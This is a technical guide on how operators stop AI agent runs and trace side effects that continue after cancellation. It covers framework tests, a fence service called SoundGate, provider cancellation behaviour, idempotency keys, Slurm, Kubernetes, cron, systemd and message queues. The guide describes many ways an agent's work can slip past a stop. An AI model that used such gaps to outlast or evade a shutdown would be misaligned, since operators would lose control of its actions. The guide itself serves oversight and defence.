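The timeout test of LlamaIndex found no problem, but the LlamaIndex report includes timeouts among the affected cases, so a reviewer should not assume from the test that every LlamaIndex workflow is unaffected.

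The 13 reports do not show how common the problem is. Nobody knows how many runs they came from, and LangGraph appears most often partly because it has the largest public tracker. The count is a lower bound, since users who never notice a late effect do not report it. Other users in the trackers asked the more basic question of how to stop a running agent at all.

### What has changed since the tests

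Khan tested version 1.10.0 of Microsoft Agent Framework, which reached 1.26.0 in mid-November 2026. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's notes, lists two improvements to how the framework's Python version stops work.

Version 1.25.0, released on 7 November, ends the shell's whole process group when a command times out in a "stateless" shell, which runs each command in a new process. By default, however, the shell tool keeps one long-lived session open for all commands, according to the package description for *agent-framework-tools 1.0.0b261112*. The release note mentions neither this default mode nor cancellation by the user, so a team that relies on either should test it.

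Version 1.26.0 followed on 13 November and changed how code is stopped in Hyperlight, a sandbox where the framework can run code written by the model. Cancelling now interrupts the code inside the sandbox, and the code has a default time limit of 30 seconds. *Host callbacks*, functions outside the sandbox that the code can call, still cannot be interrupted and must enforce their own limits. An agent may well use these callbacks to act outside the sandbox, so the change is more reliable for stopping a runaway calculation than for preventing a payment after cancellation.

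Neither change addresses the case in the tests, an ordinary Python function on a worker thread. Two other changes make stopping harder or more confusing. The .NET version 1.28.0, also from November, no longer supports cancellation in its built-in server for A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks. Developers who need cancellation have to write their own request handler. Python version 1.25.0 introduced a default 30-second limit on the framework's requests to MCP tools. If a remote tool needs 40 seconds, the agent now receives a timeout, but the tool's server may still finish the work.

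For later versions of three other frameworks, *Airlock* summarises the controls from official documentation and released code, without repeating the late-effect tests.

- *OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0* cancels asynchronous tools at their next `await` and does not stop synchronous ones, which matches the test results for 0.17.7.
- *LangGraph 1.2.16* stops the worker that carries out the run, but a tool call may already have started.
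- *CrewAI 1.15.28* has limits on time and on the number of iterations but no stop function, so an application has to cancel the surrounding Python task itself.

### A fence where the side effect would happen

One way to prevent a late refund is to end the refund tool's thread. Another is to let the thread finish but block its payment with a *fence*, a check that rejects anything from a stopped run at the place where a side effect would commit. A fence works even if nobody can find or end the program that is still running.

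Fences come from distributed computing, where a program that seemed to have crashed can resume. Suppose a storage service gives one program permission number 7 to write to a file. The program freezes, its permission expires, and a second program receives number 8. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the storage service rejects the write because 7 is out of date.

Khan applied this idea to agents in SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool acts, a wrapper around the tool sends SoundGate the identity of the run and a key for the action, such as "refund for order 512". The tool goes ahead only if SoundGate answers "release". SoundGate makes its checks in a fixed order:

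1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in the same run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

Cancelling a run also discards any of its actions that are waiting for approval. In the refund example, the worker thread still finishes checking the order at ten seconds, but SoundGate then blocks the payment. In the tests, SoundGate blocked the effects that came after cancellation in all six frameworks. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript and required no changes to the frameworks' source code.

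Khan tested SoundGate on 20 simulated customer-service conversations from the public benchmark τ-bench. It delayed each write by a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. It did not wrongly refuse any of the 20 writes. The delay is longer if SoundGate saves each decision to disk before answering, so that its record of cancelled runs survives a crash. In a separate load test of that mode, median delays were roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the time a model takes to respond.

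The guarantee depends on every side effect passing through SoundGate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it keeps acting after a cancellation, without warning. Khan considers finding every tool that needs wrapping in a large codebase the real difficulty of adopting SoundGate.

On Linux, an operator can reduce this risk by blocking all the tools' network connections except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service, and the developer can fix it. The network block does not cover files on a shared disk or messages between programs on the same machine, which need separate restrictions. The wrapper must also refuse every action while SoundGate is unreachable, so an outage halts the agent's outside work.

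This kind of fence does not stop computation, so a cancelled tool can keep using processor time and reading data as long as it attempts no side effect that SoundGate controls.

The refund also still goes out if the user cancels in the short time between SoundGate releasing it and the tool sending it. A provider can prevent this by checking the run's status as part of the write, as the storage service does with its permission numbers, but an agent that uses several providers would need such a check at each of them.

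Once a provider has accepted a request, SoundGate can no longer affect it. Khan's example is a payment capture that the tool has sent but the payment service has not yet answered. Some actions also take several requests. A card payment may need an authorisation, which reserves the money, and then a capture, which collects it. If the operator cancels the run between the two, SoundGate refuses the capture, but the reservation stays on the customer's card until it expires or somebody asks the payment service to release it.

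## Requests that a provider has already accepted

A provider that accepts a request carries it out on its own machines. In the retraining example, the cloud company accepted the agent's order for a rented server before the engineer pressed Stop, and it will have the server ready at about 14:05 even if somebody unplugs the workstation. Only the provider can stop the work now, so the reviewer has to find out how far the request has progressed and what the provider's cancel function does at that stage.

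### From sent to settled

A provider completes a short request at once and reports the result in its reply. A request that takes minutes or hours usually goes through six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | The rented server | What can still prevent the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | The request has left the harness | The order is on the network | A network failure or a refusal |
| Received | The provider's computer has read the request | The provider checks the account and its limits | A refusal |
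| Accepted | The provider has stored the request and agreed to work on it | The order waits for a free machine | A cancellation or a fault at the provider |
| Running | The provider's programs are doing the work | The provider sets up the disk and network address | A cancellation, if the provider can interrupt the work |
| Committed | The effect goes ahead whatever anyone asks | The server exists and costs money | Nothing; somebody has to delete the server |
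| Settled | The provider has recorded a final result | The order is marked "done" | Nothing |

When a provider marks an order for a server as "done", it has finished processing the order, but the server keeps costing money until somebody deletes it. Parts of a large request can also be at different stages. If an agent submits 1,000 documents for translation in one request, 300 may be finished while the rest are still waiting.

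A request becomes harder to cancel as it progresses. Zhu and Wang note that a provider can often simply discard a proposed task, but an accepted task may already have queued messages, and a running one may have passed credentials to other programs.

### Status 202 and the operation identifier

A server replies with HTTP status code 202 when it has accepted a request but not finished the work. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), defines the code, and the reference page *202 Accepted* reproduces the definition. According to the page, the server might never act on the request, because a later check may disallow it, and the code is "intentionally noncommittal". The code lets a server pass work to another program, such as one that runs once a day, without keeping the client connected until then.

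HTTP has no way to send a second status code when the work ends, so the client has to ask whether it has finished. The reply should describe the current status and point to where the client can check it later. The provider usually returns an *operation identifier*, a short string such as `resp_123`. Anyone with permission can send this identifier to the provider and get the current status, from any machine and long after the harness has ended. A reviewer can copy the identifiers from the harness's log and follow the work from an administrator's account.

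Some providers show that they have accepted a request in the body of the reply rather than with the HTTP status code 202. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a new batch of model requests starts with the status `in_progress`, so a reviewer who searches a log only for 202 can miss accepted work.

A provider can also accept a deletion before carrying it out. Under an earlier version of the HTTP standard, quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015), a server should answer a deletion request with 202 if the deletion would probably succeed but had not happened yet. A reviewer who deletes the rented server and receives a 202 has to check later that the rented server is gone.

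### What closing the connection does

Once the provider has accepted a request and returned an identifier, it no longer needs the connection. Closing the connection, or killing the harness that opened it, usually does not cancel the request.

Whether a killed harness leaves an OpenAI model response running depends on one setting in the request. In *background mode*, the response continues when the connection drops, and the client can fetch it later. If the client waits for an ordinary response instead, closing the connection cancels it. The cancel function accepts only background responses, according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*.

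A leftover response might only cost money. If the model calls a tool that the harness was supposed to run, nothing runs it. But OpenAI can run some tools itself, including tools on remote MCP servers, and those can cause side effects after the harness has stopped.

For tool calls over HTTP, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) has an unusual requirement that the server must treat a disconnection as a cancellation, although it may ignore the cancellation if the work has finished or cannot be cancelled. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) adds that the server "should" stop work as soon as practical, and "should" permits exceptions in such standards. It also forbids the server from sending any more messages about the request, so the client does not learn whether the work stopped in time. If the tool server runs as a local program and communicates through its input and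 output, the client has to send an explicit cancellation that names the request.

### When the reply is lost

If the network fails just after the agent orders the server, the harness may log only a timeout. The log then doesn't show whether the order never reached the provider, the provider received it but hasn't yet acted, or the server already exists.

Some errors show that the provider received nothing, such as a failure to find the provider's address or open a connection. After a timeout while waiting for the reply, the provider may or may not have received the request, so the reviewer has to check the provider's records. An operation marked "queued" or "running" shows that the provider received the request and has not finished processing it. A new server or charge shows that the provider acted, and its creation time and settings help match it to the request.

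If the reviewer finds neither an operation nor an effect, the provider may not have listed the operation yet, or the request may still be on its way, for example because the company's own gateway is holding it. The reviewer should search again once any automatic retries have ended, and record the outcome as unknown until then.

*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across several machines, reports a test with deliberately lost replies. In six of eight trials, a proxy blocked the message that confirmed acceptance and closed the connection. The agents completed their work in all eight trials, so a caller that treated the missing confirmation as a failure would have been wrong in all six.

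### Asking again with an idempotency key

Sending an unanswered request again can produce a second server, payment or email. To prevent this, a client can attach an *idempotency key*, a unique label for the action it wants. The provider stores the key with the result. If the same request arrives again with that key, the provider returns the stored result instead of acting again. If a different request arrives with that key, the provider rejects the request.

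In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) tested this on the payment company Stripe, in a test mode that moves no real money. Their 210 trials included repeated requests, duplicate deliveries and keys reused with changed content. Every trial that should have created a payment created exactly one.

A worker can provide similar protection itself. In *Nexus*, a task is assigned to the first request to create its folder. If the request is repeated, the worker rejects it while the task is running and returns the saved report afterward, without calling the model again. Every trial used this protection, so the test does not show how many duplicates it prevented.

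An idempotency key prevents duplicates only while the provider stores it. The email service Resend documents a retention period of 24 hours, and repeating a request after that can send a second email. Duplicates can also occur when the model calls the tool again after a timeout. If the harness generates a new key for that call, the provider cannot recognise the repeat. The harness therefore has to tie the key to the intended action and reuse it for every attempt.

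MCP's request IDs cannot serve as idempotency keys. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken reply stream loses the request, and the client must send it again with a new ID. A payment tool therefore needs a separate idempotency key among its inputs.

An idempotency key only stops a request from taking effect twice. If the original order never arrived, a reviewer who resends it to find out what happened will order the server. A reviewer who wants to stop the work should look up the operation instead, and resend the request only if somebody still wants the result.

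### What providers promise when a client cancels

The table compares six common cases. The OpenAI and Anthropic entries follow OpenAI's page on cancelling a response, OpenAI's *Cancel batch* and Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch*. A *batch* is a large set of model requests that the provider processes in the background at a lower price. The Google entry describes the standard interface that many Google Cloud services use.

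| Work to cancel | What the provider promises | What may still complete | What costs money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google long-running operation | A best effort, where the service supports cancellation | The whole operation | Depends on the service |
| OpenAI background response | To cancel it; sending the cancellation twice does no harm | A response that finishes first | OpenAI's guide gives no rule for cancelled responses |
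| OpenAI batch | To reach "cancelled" within about 10 minutes | Requests that finish before then | Assume that finished requests do |
| Anthropic message batch | To accept a cancellation until processing ends | Requests in progress, possibly all that remain | Successful requests |
| Card payment before capture | To release the reserved money | Nothing, once the cancellation has succeeded | The customer pays nothing |
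| Card payment after capture | No cancellation | The payment stands | The customer has paid, unless the seller gives a refund |

In Google's interface, a successful reply to a cancellation request means only that Google has started trying to cancel the operation. The client must look up the operation to see whether it was cancelled or completed anyway. The interface also has a delete function, which is easy to misuse because it removes the record of the operation without stopping the work. A reviewer who uses it loses an easy way to follow what happens next.

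Anthropic marks a cancelled batch "canceling" and then "ended". It also marks a batch that ran to completion "ended", so that status does not show whether the cancellation stopped any requests. The reviewer should check when the cancellation was requested, how many requests succeeded and how many were cancelled. Anthropic counts a request as cancelled, and does not charge for it, if the user cancelled the batch before the request was sent to the model.

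One batch can hold up to 100,000 requests, and most batches finish within an hour, so a reviewer who waits until the next morning may find nothing left to cancel. Anthropic warns that batches may go slightly over a spending limit, so a limit is not a precise substitute for cancelling.

OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* gives 24 hours as the time for processing a batch, so an agent's batch can still be active long after the run has ended. If the batch is cancelled, it can stay in the state "cancelling" for up to ten minutes, after which the output file contains any partial results. A count taken in the first minute may be too low.

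The status "cancelled" may not be final. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, Jha (2025) describes a test on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Jha cancelled a background response within a second of starting it, and the service reported it as cancelled. A few minutes later, the same status check returned "completed" and the full response.

A volunteer moderator replied that this was a known limitation and that cancellation was only best-effort. The reply is not an official statement of Microsoft's terms, and the service may have changed since July 2025. The moderator also recommended discarding such late results, which applications should log first. Reviewers should check a cancelled operation again after several minutes.

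Card payments have a clearer cutoff for cancellation, which is capture. A successful cancellation before capture releases the reserved money. After capture, the seller can only return money with a refund, which is a new action. If a stopped agent might have sent a capture request around the time of the cancellation, the reviewer has to check the payment's final status to learn which request the provider handled first.

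### Work handed to another agent

When an agent delegates work to another agent, the second agent's server becomes the provider. The first agent can ask about the work and request a cancellation, but the second agent's server controls what happens.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles long-running work through an extension called *Tasks*. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, gives video conversion, database migration and multi-step agent workflows as examples of such work. *Tasks* lets a server answer a tool call with a task, which has an identifier and a status, instead of a finished result. The server decides for each call whether to do this, so the same tool may finish immediately in one run and leave a task behind in another.

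The server must acknowledge a cancellation but, as *Airlock* pointed out, does not have to stop the work. After the acknowledgement, the task may stay in the state "working" and may end as "completed". The client may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, and does not have to check the status again. Deleting this data can erase the reviewer's only copy of the task's identifier, so the harness should write each identifier to a log that survives the run.

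A reviewer has to read both the task's status and its result, because MCP marks a task "completed" even if the tool reported an error. A failed task or tool may have changed something before it failed.

Earlier versions of MCP could list tasks, but the July 2026 revision removed this function. Chang and McCaffrey (2026) explain in *Tasks Extension* that many servers cannot identify which tasks belong to which caller, so a list might expose one customer's tasks to another. On such servers, only hard-to-guess identifiers protect the tasks. Anyone with a task's identifier may be able to check or cancel it, but a reviewer without the identifier cannot find the task through the protocol.

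A server has to store a task before it returns the task's identifier. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the task may exist even though no client knows its identifier. The server should treat the broken connection as a cancellation, but the reviewer cannot confirm through MCP that it did.

A cancellation request can also fail in A2A, the protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. According to *cancelTask method*, the documentation of an A2A client library, the task may already have finished or may not support cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its A2A cancel function, states only that the client should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation, so a lack of updates is poor evidence that the work has stopped.

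The status reported after a cancellation can also be misleading. In the Agno agent framework, "canceled" means that the server has registered the cancellation request, and Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* warns that a worker may still be running. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* describes a server that rejects a cancellation if the task isn't running, so an error may mean that the task has already finished.

*CancelTask*, part of the defence company Anduril's task-management software, has a more useful rule. If the software has not yet sent the task to an agent, it cancels the task immediately. If it has already sent the task, the receiving agent decides, and must either mark the task as cancelled or explain why it cannot cancel it. The reviewer then gets an answer from the agent that has the work, although that answer is only the agent's own report.

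The second agent may also have ordered servers, made payments or delegated work of its own. Cancelling its task affects those operations only if its developers designed it to. If the reviewer cannot get a status or a final receipt from such an agent, and cannot block its later actions, Zhu and Wang would classify the result as indeterminate, however much time has passed.

### Reconciling an unanswered request

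Tong and colleagues designed AID-Guard, a prototype that sits between an agent and its providers, for requests whose outcome is unknown. It keeps each approval tied to at most one effect. In their example, a user approves a single reimbursement email. The provider may send the email but fail to deliver its reply. If the agent then sends the email again, the recipient may get two. If the system assumes the request failed and issues a new approval, both the delayed original and its replacement may go out.

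AID-Guard handles the email in four steps:

1. It saves the exact request and a record of the attempt to disk before sending anything.
2. It sends the request with an idempotency key that is tied to that content.
3. If no reply arrives, it treats the approval as used and asks the provider for the final result.
4. It frees the approval, or allows one replacement, only after establishing that the original had no effect and can no longer have one.

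The effect of a stop also depends on whether AID-Guard has saved the attempt. If the user withdraws the approval before then, AID-Guard refuses to send the email. Withdrawing it later prevents further approvals but does not cancel the submitted request, and neither does withdrawing the key used to make it. AID-Guard keeps the attempt open until it has *reconciled* it, that is, established from the provider's records what happened. Stopping the local retry is not enough, because an earlier attempt may still be on its way.

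For the fourth step, the provider must let AID-Guard identify the original request and close it permanently, so that a delayed copy is rejected. The provider must also report whether the request took effect before it was closed, and keep that answer for long enough. Many interfaces do not offer all of this. When one doesn't, AID-Guard leaves the approval marked as used and the outcome as uncertain, with no automatic retry or replacement, until an operator checks the provider's records.

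Tong and colleagues tried this approach with real services. In 30 Stripe trials, they cancelled an existing payment that had collected no money, confirmed that Stripe refused to complete it, and then made one replacement. In ten others, they simulated a crash after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before the local program recorded the cancellation. After the restart, the program allowed a replacement only after checking with Stripe. Ten trials with scheduled emails at Resend also produced no duplicates.

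The researchers also sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time for each of 30 new payments. The cancellation took effect every time, but 30 trials in test mode do not show that it always would, and the researchers don't claim that it would.

The AID-Guard prototype is slow. A normal action took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 without it, and recovery after a lost reply averaged about 10 seconds. That would be tiresome in an interactive tool, but acceptable for payments or when reviewing a stopped run. Like SoundGate, AID-Guard covers only the routes its operators set up to pass through it.

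### Listing accepted operations at the provider

The harness's log shows what the agent tried to do, but it can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's signed log passes every integrity check and lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway's records list four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Because the account is shared, the gateway's records cannot show who sent it. An account used by a single agent removes much of this doubt, but somebody has to set it up before the run.

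A reviewer should therefore start from each provider's list and compare it with the harness's log. The list should run from just before the run began until some time after the stop, because a request sent just before the stop may appear late. The reviewer should preferably use an administrator's account that can read everything, since the agent's account may show only part of the work.

| Provider | How to find accepted work | What the reviewer can miss |
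|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | The operations list of each service | Other projects or regions, and services without such a list |
| OpenAI | The list of batches; background responses by identifier | Responses whose data OpenAI has already deleted |
| Anthropic | The list of message batches in the workspace | Batches in other workspaces |
| Payment company | Payments by creation time, including uncaptured ones | Payments made through another account |
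| A2A server | The task list | Tasks that the reviewer's account may not see |
| MCP server | Each task by its identifier | Tasks whose identifier nobody recorded, and expired tasks |

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. For customers who have chosen not to let OpenAI store their data, a background response is available for only about ten minutes. A reviewer who looks half an hour later and finds nothing should also check the usage and billing records, because the response may still have run and cost money. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps batch results for 29 days.

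A2A's task list is more useful than MCP's single lookups, but it includes only tasks visible to the logged-in caller, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. Some servers, including Vectara's, can filter the list by status, which makes it easier to find tasks that are still active.

For each operation, the reviewer should note its identifier, creation time, status and anything it has created. The reviewer should also explain any entry that appears in the provider's list or the harness's log but not both. The reviewer then cancels the unwanted operations and repeats the listing until each has a final status.

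In the retraining example, the reviewer might find at 14:03 that the server order is still running and cancel it. If the order shows as cancelled at 14:10, the reviewer should still check the list of servers for a disk or network address the provider had already set up. If the order shows as done, the reviewer has to delete the server and follow the deletion as a new operation until the server disappears from the list.

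## Job schedulers, timers and queues

Work that has not started yet has no process for a reviewer to find. In the retraining example, 20 training tasks are still waiting for free computers at 14:00, a message is waiting in a queue, and a timer is set to rerun the whole retraining at 02:00. Each of these depends on a program that was running before the agent started and will keep running after the agent stops.

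### Triggers and instances

A *trigger* is a stored rule that starts work at a set time or when an event happens. Each piece of work it starts is an *instance*. The timer on the office server is a trigger, and the retraining it starts at 02:00 on Tuesday is one instance.

A trigger, such as a timer, and the job it starts usually have to be stopped separately. If a reviewer deletes a daily retraining timer at 02:10 on Tuesday, after that day's retraining has started, Tuesday's run continues but Wednesday's does not start. If the reviewer ends Tuesday's run instead, the timer starts another on Wednesday. A reviewer therefore has to check for both, and should usually disable the trigger first, because some schedulers start an overdue run as soon as the previous one ends.

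| System | Trigger | Command that lists triggers | Instance | Command that lists instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm | An entry in a Slurm-managed timetable | `scrontab -l` | A job | `squeue --all` |
| Kubernetes | A CronJob | `kubectl get cronjobs -A` | A Job and its pods | `kubectl get jobs,pods -A` |
| cron | A line in a timetable | `crontab -l` | A process | `ps` |
| systemd | A timer | `systemctl list-timers --all` | A service | `systemctl list-units --type=service` |

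All these lists have gaps. None of them shows the schedules that code-hosting services keep for automatic builds, for example.

### Batch clusters with Slurm

Slurm, developed by SchedMD, is a widely used scheduler for computing clusters. An agent submits a script with the command `sbatch`. According to SchedMD's *sbatch* documentation, the command exits as soon as Slurm's controller has received the script and given the job an ID. The job may then wait a long time for free computers, and it no longer needs the shell or harness that submitted it.

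Deleting the script file does not cancel the job, because the controller already has the script. Slurm doesn't copy any other files, so the job uses whatever versions of its programs and data exist when it runs. Deleting those files may make the job fail or change what it does, but the job will still start.

The command `scancel` ends a Slurm job. According to SchedMD's *scancel*, Slurm sends SIGTERM to the job's *steps*, the programs that the job script launches through Slurm, waits for a period that the administrator sets, and then sends SIGKILL to any that remain. Cancelling a single step leaves the job running. Adding `--signal=KILL` ends the active steps without cancelling the job, so the script may go on to its next command.

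The 40 training tasks would normally form a *job array*, which runs one script many times with different index numbers. If the tasks are numbered from 0 and started in order, `scancel "1237_[20-39]"` cancels the 20 waiting tasks in array 1237 and lets the eight running ones finish. The command `scancel 1237` cancels all the unfinished tasks.

Cancelling a job can also start another job that depends on it. The University of Groningen's *Job dependencies* lists the main types of dependency but, for `after`, mentions only the start of the earlier job. SchedMD's manual adds that cancelling the earlier job also satisfies an `after` dependency.

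| Dependency type | When the dependent job may start | If somebody cancels the earlier job |
|---|---|---|
| `after` | The earlier job has started, or somebody has cancelled it | The dependent job may start |
| `afterany`, the default | The earlier job has ended in any state | The dependent job may start |
| `afternotok` | The earlier job has failed | SchedMD's list of failures does not mention cancellation; assume that the dependent job may start |
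| `afterok` | The earlier job has succeeded | The dependent job never starts |
| `singleton` | All earlier jobs with the same name and user have ended | The dependent job may start |

In the retraining example, the job that copies the best model into live use has an `afterok` dependency, so it waits for all 40 training tasks to succeed. If the reviewer cancels the training, the copy job can never start. By default it stays in the queue with the reason `DependencyNeverSatisfied`, and it will not run even if somebody later reruns the training under the same job ID.

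If the agent had not specified a dependency type, Slurm would have used `afterany`. Cancelling the training would then have released the dependent job, which could have deployed the best of the 12 finished models. A reviewer should therefore cancel or hold dependent jobs before cancelling the jobs they are waiting for. Dependent jobs can belong to other users, so searching only the agent's account may miss them.

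Slurm can also run jobs on a schedule if the administrator has enabled this. SchedMD's *scrontab* explains that removing a user's timetable cancels the waiting jobs but lets running ones finish. Cancelling a scheduled job also cancels all its future runs, which is unusual among schedulers. *How to set up Slurm-managed cronjobs*, from the German computing centre DKRZ, shows the cancellation failing with an error until the user adds `--cron`. Slurm then comments out the job's timetable entry by starting each line with `#DISABLED`, and anyone who can edit the timetable can reactivate the entry by removing that mark.

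The reviewer lists jobs mainly with `squeue`. According to SchedMD's *squeue*, the command shows only pending, running and completing jobs by default, and leaves out jobs in any *partition* (a group of the cluster's computers) that is hidden or closed to the reviewer's group. The option `--all` adds those partitions. `--states=all` adds finished jobs, but the controller deletes its records of these after a while, so older ones appear only in the accounting records, which `sacct` displays.

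The list also drops each dependency once it is satisfied, so it no longer shows which job had to end before a running job could start. A job marked "completing" may still have active processes. Some clusters hide other users' jobs from ordinary accounts, as HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* recommends, so a reviewer should use an administrator's account.

### Kubernetes Jobs and CronJobs

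Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines. Its smallest unit is a *pod*, one or more containers that run together on one machine. A *Job* creates pods until enough of them have finished successfully, and a *CronJob* creates Jobs on a schedule. The details below are for version 1.36.

Kubernetes' *Jobs* explains that a Job starts a new pod if its first one is deleted or lost in a hardware failure, so a reviewer can't stop an unwanted program just by deleting its pod. If pods keep failing, the Job by default retries up to six times, with a delay that starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time, up to six minutes. A reviewer who checks during one of these delays finds no pod and may wrongly conclude that the work is over. Killing the program inside the container may not work either, because one common setting makes Kubernetes restart the container in the same pod.

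To end the work, the reviewer has to delete or suspend the Job. Suspending it sends SIGTERM to the running pods, gives them time to save their progress, and keeps the Job so that somebody can resume it. This suits a reviewer who hasn't yet decided whether the company wants the result. Deleting the Job with `kubectl`, the standard command-line tool, also deletes its pods. Other programs can delete a Job without deleting its pods, so the reviewer should list the pods afterwards to check that they are gone.

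Kubernetes' *CronJob* states that suspending a CronJob prevents new Jobs from starting but does not affect those that have already started. Editing the CronJob doesn't change running Jobs either. Several Jobs from one CronJob may be running at once, because by default a new one starts even if the last has not finished.

An administrator can forbid a CronJob's runs from overlapping, but ending a long Job may then cause Kubernetes to start the run that the Job was blocking. The reviewer can avoid this by suspending the CronJob before ending its Jobs.

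When a suspended CronJob is resumed, Kubernetes also counts the runs that came due during the suspension as missed, and starts missed runs immediately unless the CronJob has a deadline for late starts. If a reviewer suspends a nightly retraining job on Friday and a colleague resumes it at 10:00 on Monday, retraining starts then instead of at 02:00 on Tuesday. If the colleague first sets a deadline of 200 seconds, Kubernetes skips runs that are more than 200 seconds late.

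Deleting the CronJob with `kubectl` removes the schedule, its Jobs and their pods. This also removes evidence, so the reviewer should save the definitions and logs first.

`kubectl get` normally covers only one *namespace*, a named division of the cluster, so the commands in the first table include `-A` to cover all of them. By default, a CronJob keeps only its last three successful Jobs and its last failed one, so the 09:00 run of an hourly CronJob may be missing from the list by early afternoon, even though it ran and had side effects. On clusters older than version 1.31, a Job could appear as complete or failed while some of its pods were still shutting down.

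### cron and systemd timers

Cron is the traditional Unix program for running commands on a schedule. Each account can have a timetable, called a *crontab*, in which each line gives a time and a command. Cron starts the command as a new process at that time, and deleting the line afterwards does not end the process.

`crontab -l` lists the cron jobs of only one account, so a reviewer has to run it for every account the agent could use. It omits the machine-wide entries in `/etc/crontab` and `/etc/cron.d`, as well as one-time commands the agent scheduled with `at`, which `atq` lists.

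Systemd keeps the trigger and the instance in separate files, such as `retrain.timer` and `retrain.service`. Stopping the timer does not stop a service that is already running. If the reviewer stops only the service, the timer can start it again. In that case, `systemctl stop` shows a warning that lists the units that could restart it, according to systemd's *systemctl*. A stopped timer can also start again when the machine restarts, if it is set to load at startup. `systemctl disable --now retrain.timer` stops the timer and removes that setting.

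The order matters here too, because if a run lasts past the next scheduled time, systemd by default starts the service again as soon as that run finishes. An option added in version 257 makes the timer wait for the next scheduled time instead.

Suppose the reviewer switches off the office server at 18:00 and back on at 09:00, so it is off when the retraining is due at 02:00. Cron doesn't make up the missed run, as Flavio Copes' *Handle missed and randomized runs* points out, and next starts the retraining at 02:00 the following night. A systemd timer does the same by default. But if the timer is set to `Persistent=true`, systemd stores the time of the last run on disk and starts the missed run when the server comes back on, seven hours late.

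Catching up on a missed run makes sense for a backup, but Copes warns that a late billing run could surprise customers. For a reviewer, the main risk is that the server may restart long after everyone has stopped watching. A timer can also have a random delay, which applies to missed runs too. With the 30-minute maximum in Copes's example, a reviewer who checks five minutes after the restart could see nothing because the job hasn't started yet.

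According to systemd's timer manual, the same catch-up happens when somebody stops a persistent timer and later restarts it. To skip the missed run, the reviewer can erase the stored time with `systemctl clean --what=state` before restarting the timer. A machine that was asleep rather than off catches up on calendar timers even without the `Persistent` setting, but only once for each timer, however many runs it missed. Some timers can also wake the machine.

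`systemctl list-timers` shows only timers that systemd has in memory, and it omits inactive ones unless run with `--all`. Timers that belong to individual accounts have to be listed separately with `--user`. The list of running services can miss scheduled work because, according to ArchWiki, a service that a timer starts is usually inactive between runs. Systemd can also start a service when a file appears or when another program connects to the machine. These triggers are not timers, so the reviewer has to list them with `systemctl list-paths` and `systemctl list-sockets`.

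### Message queues

A queued task has no scheduled start time and begins when a worker reaches its message. In the retraining example, the agent queued a message to delete the previous model's files. A reviewer who sees the deletion begin may kill the worker, but that does not remove the message.

Queues keep a message until a worker reports that the task is done, so that a crash does not lose work. Amazon SQS, a widely used queue service, hides a message for a fixed time, called the *visibility timeout*, after a worker takes it. The default is 30 seconds, and the queue's owner can choose any value up to 12 hours. If the worker finishes in time, it deletes the message. Otherwise the message becomes visible again and any worker can take it.

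| Time | What happens | State of the message |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20:00 | Worker A takes the message and starts deleting files | Hidden until 14:20:30 |
| 14:20:10 | The reviewer kills worker A, with half the files gone | Still hidden |
| 14:20:15 | The reviewer checks the queue and sees no messages available | Still hidden |
| 14:20:30 | The timeout runs out | Visible |
| 14:20:31 | Worker B takes the message and starts the task from the beginning | Hidden until 14:21:01 |
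| 14:20:45 | Worker B deletes the remaining files and then the message | Gone |

The kill delayed the deletion by about half a minute. With a 12-hour timeout, the second attempt could have come in the middle of the night. A worker can also stop after finishing the task but before deleting the message, and the next worker then repeats the task. Repeating a deletion is harmless if the files are already gone, but repeating an email task can send the email twice unless the task has an idempotency key.

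This can happen even when no worker is killed. If a task takes 45 seconds and the worker does not request more time, a second worker can take the same message after 30 seconds, while the first is still working on it.

Some other queues have no fixed waiting time. RabbitMQ, for example, makes an unfinished message available again as soon as it detects that the worker's connection has closed, so a second worker may start on it almost immediately after the first one dies.

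Shutting down every worker only pauses the queue. SQS keeps messages for four days by default and for up to 14 days if the owner chooses, so a worker that somebody restarts after the weekend can still delete the model. To cancel the task, the reviewer has to remove the message:

1. Stop all the workers that read the queue, through whatever service manager would otherwise restart them.
2. Wait until the timeout of any hidden message has run out.
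3. Take the messages from the queue, read them, and delete the unwanted one.

SQS can also empty a queue with a single command, but this deletes other people's messages too. Stopping the workers interrupts the company's other work. A fence in the worker is less disruptive, but somebody must have built it in advance. Before carrying out a task, the fence checks whether the run that sent the message has been stopped.

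The reviewer can see approximately how many messages in an SQS queue are available, hidden or delayed. The message that worker A took is hidden, so the number of available messages does not include it. These counts do not show what the messages contain or who sent them. To read a message, the reviewer has to take it, which hides it from the workers for a while and adds to its number of attempts. After a certain number of attempts, many queues move a message to a *dead-letter queue* for failed tasks. The reviewer should check that queue as well, because an operator can later move its messages back.

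### Work that starts when a signal stops

A monitoring program may check for a message from a server every minute and start a replacement if none arrives. In the case Lu describes, an agent sends the regular message, so stopping the agent starts a task.

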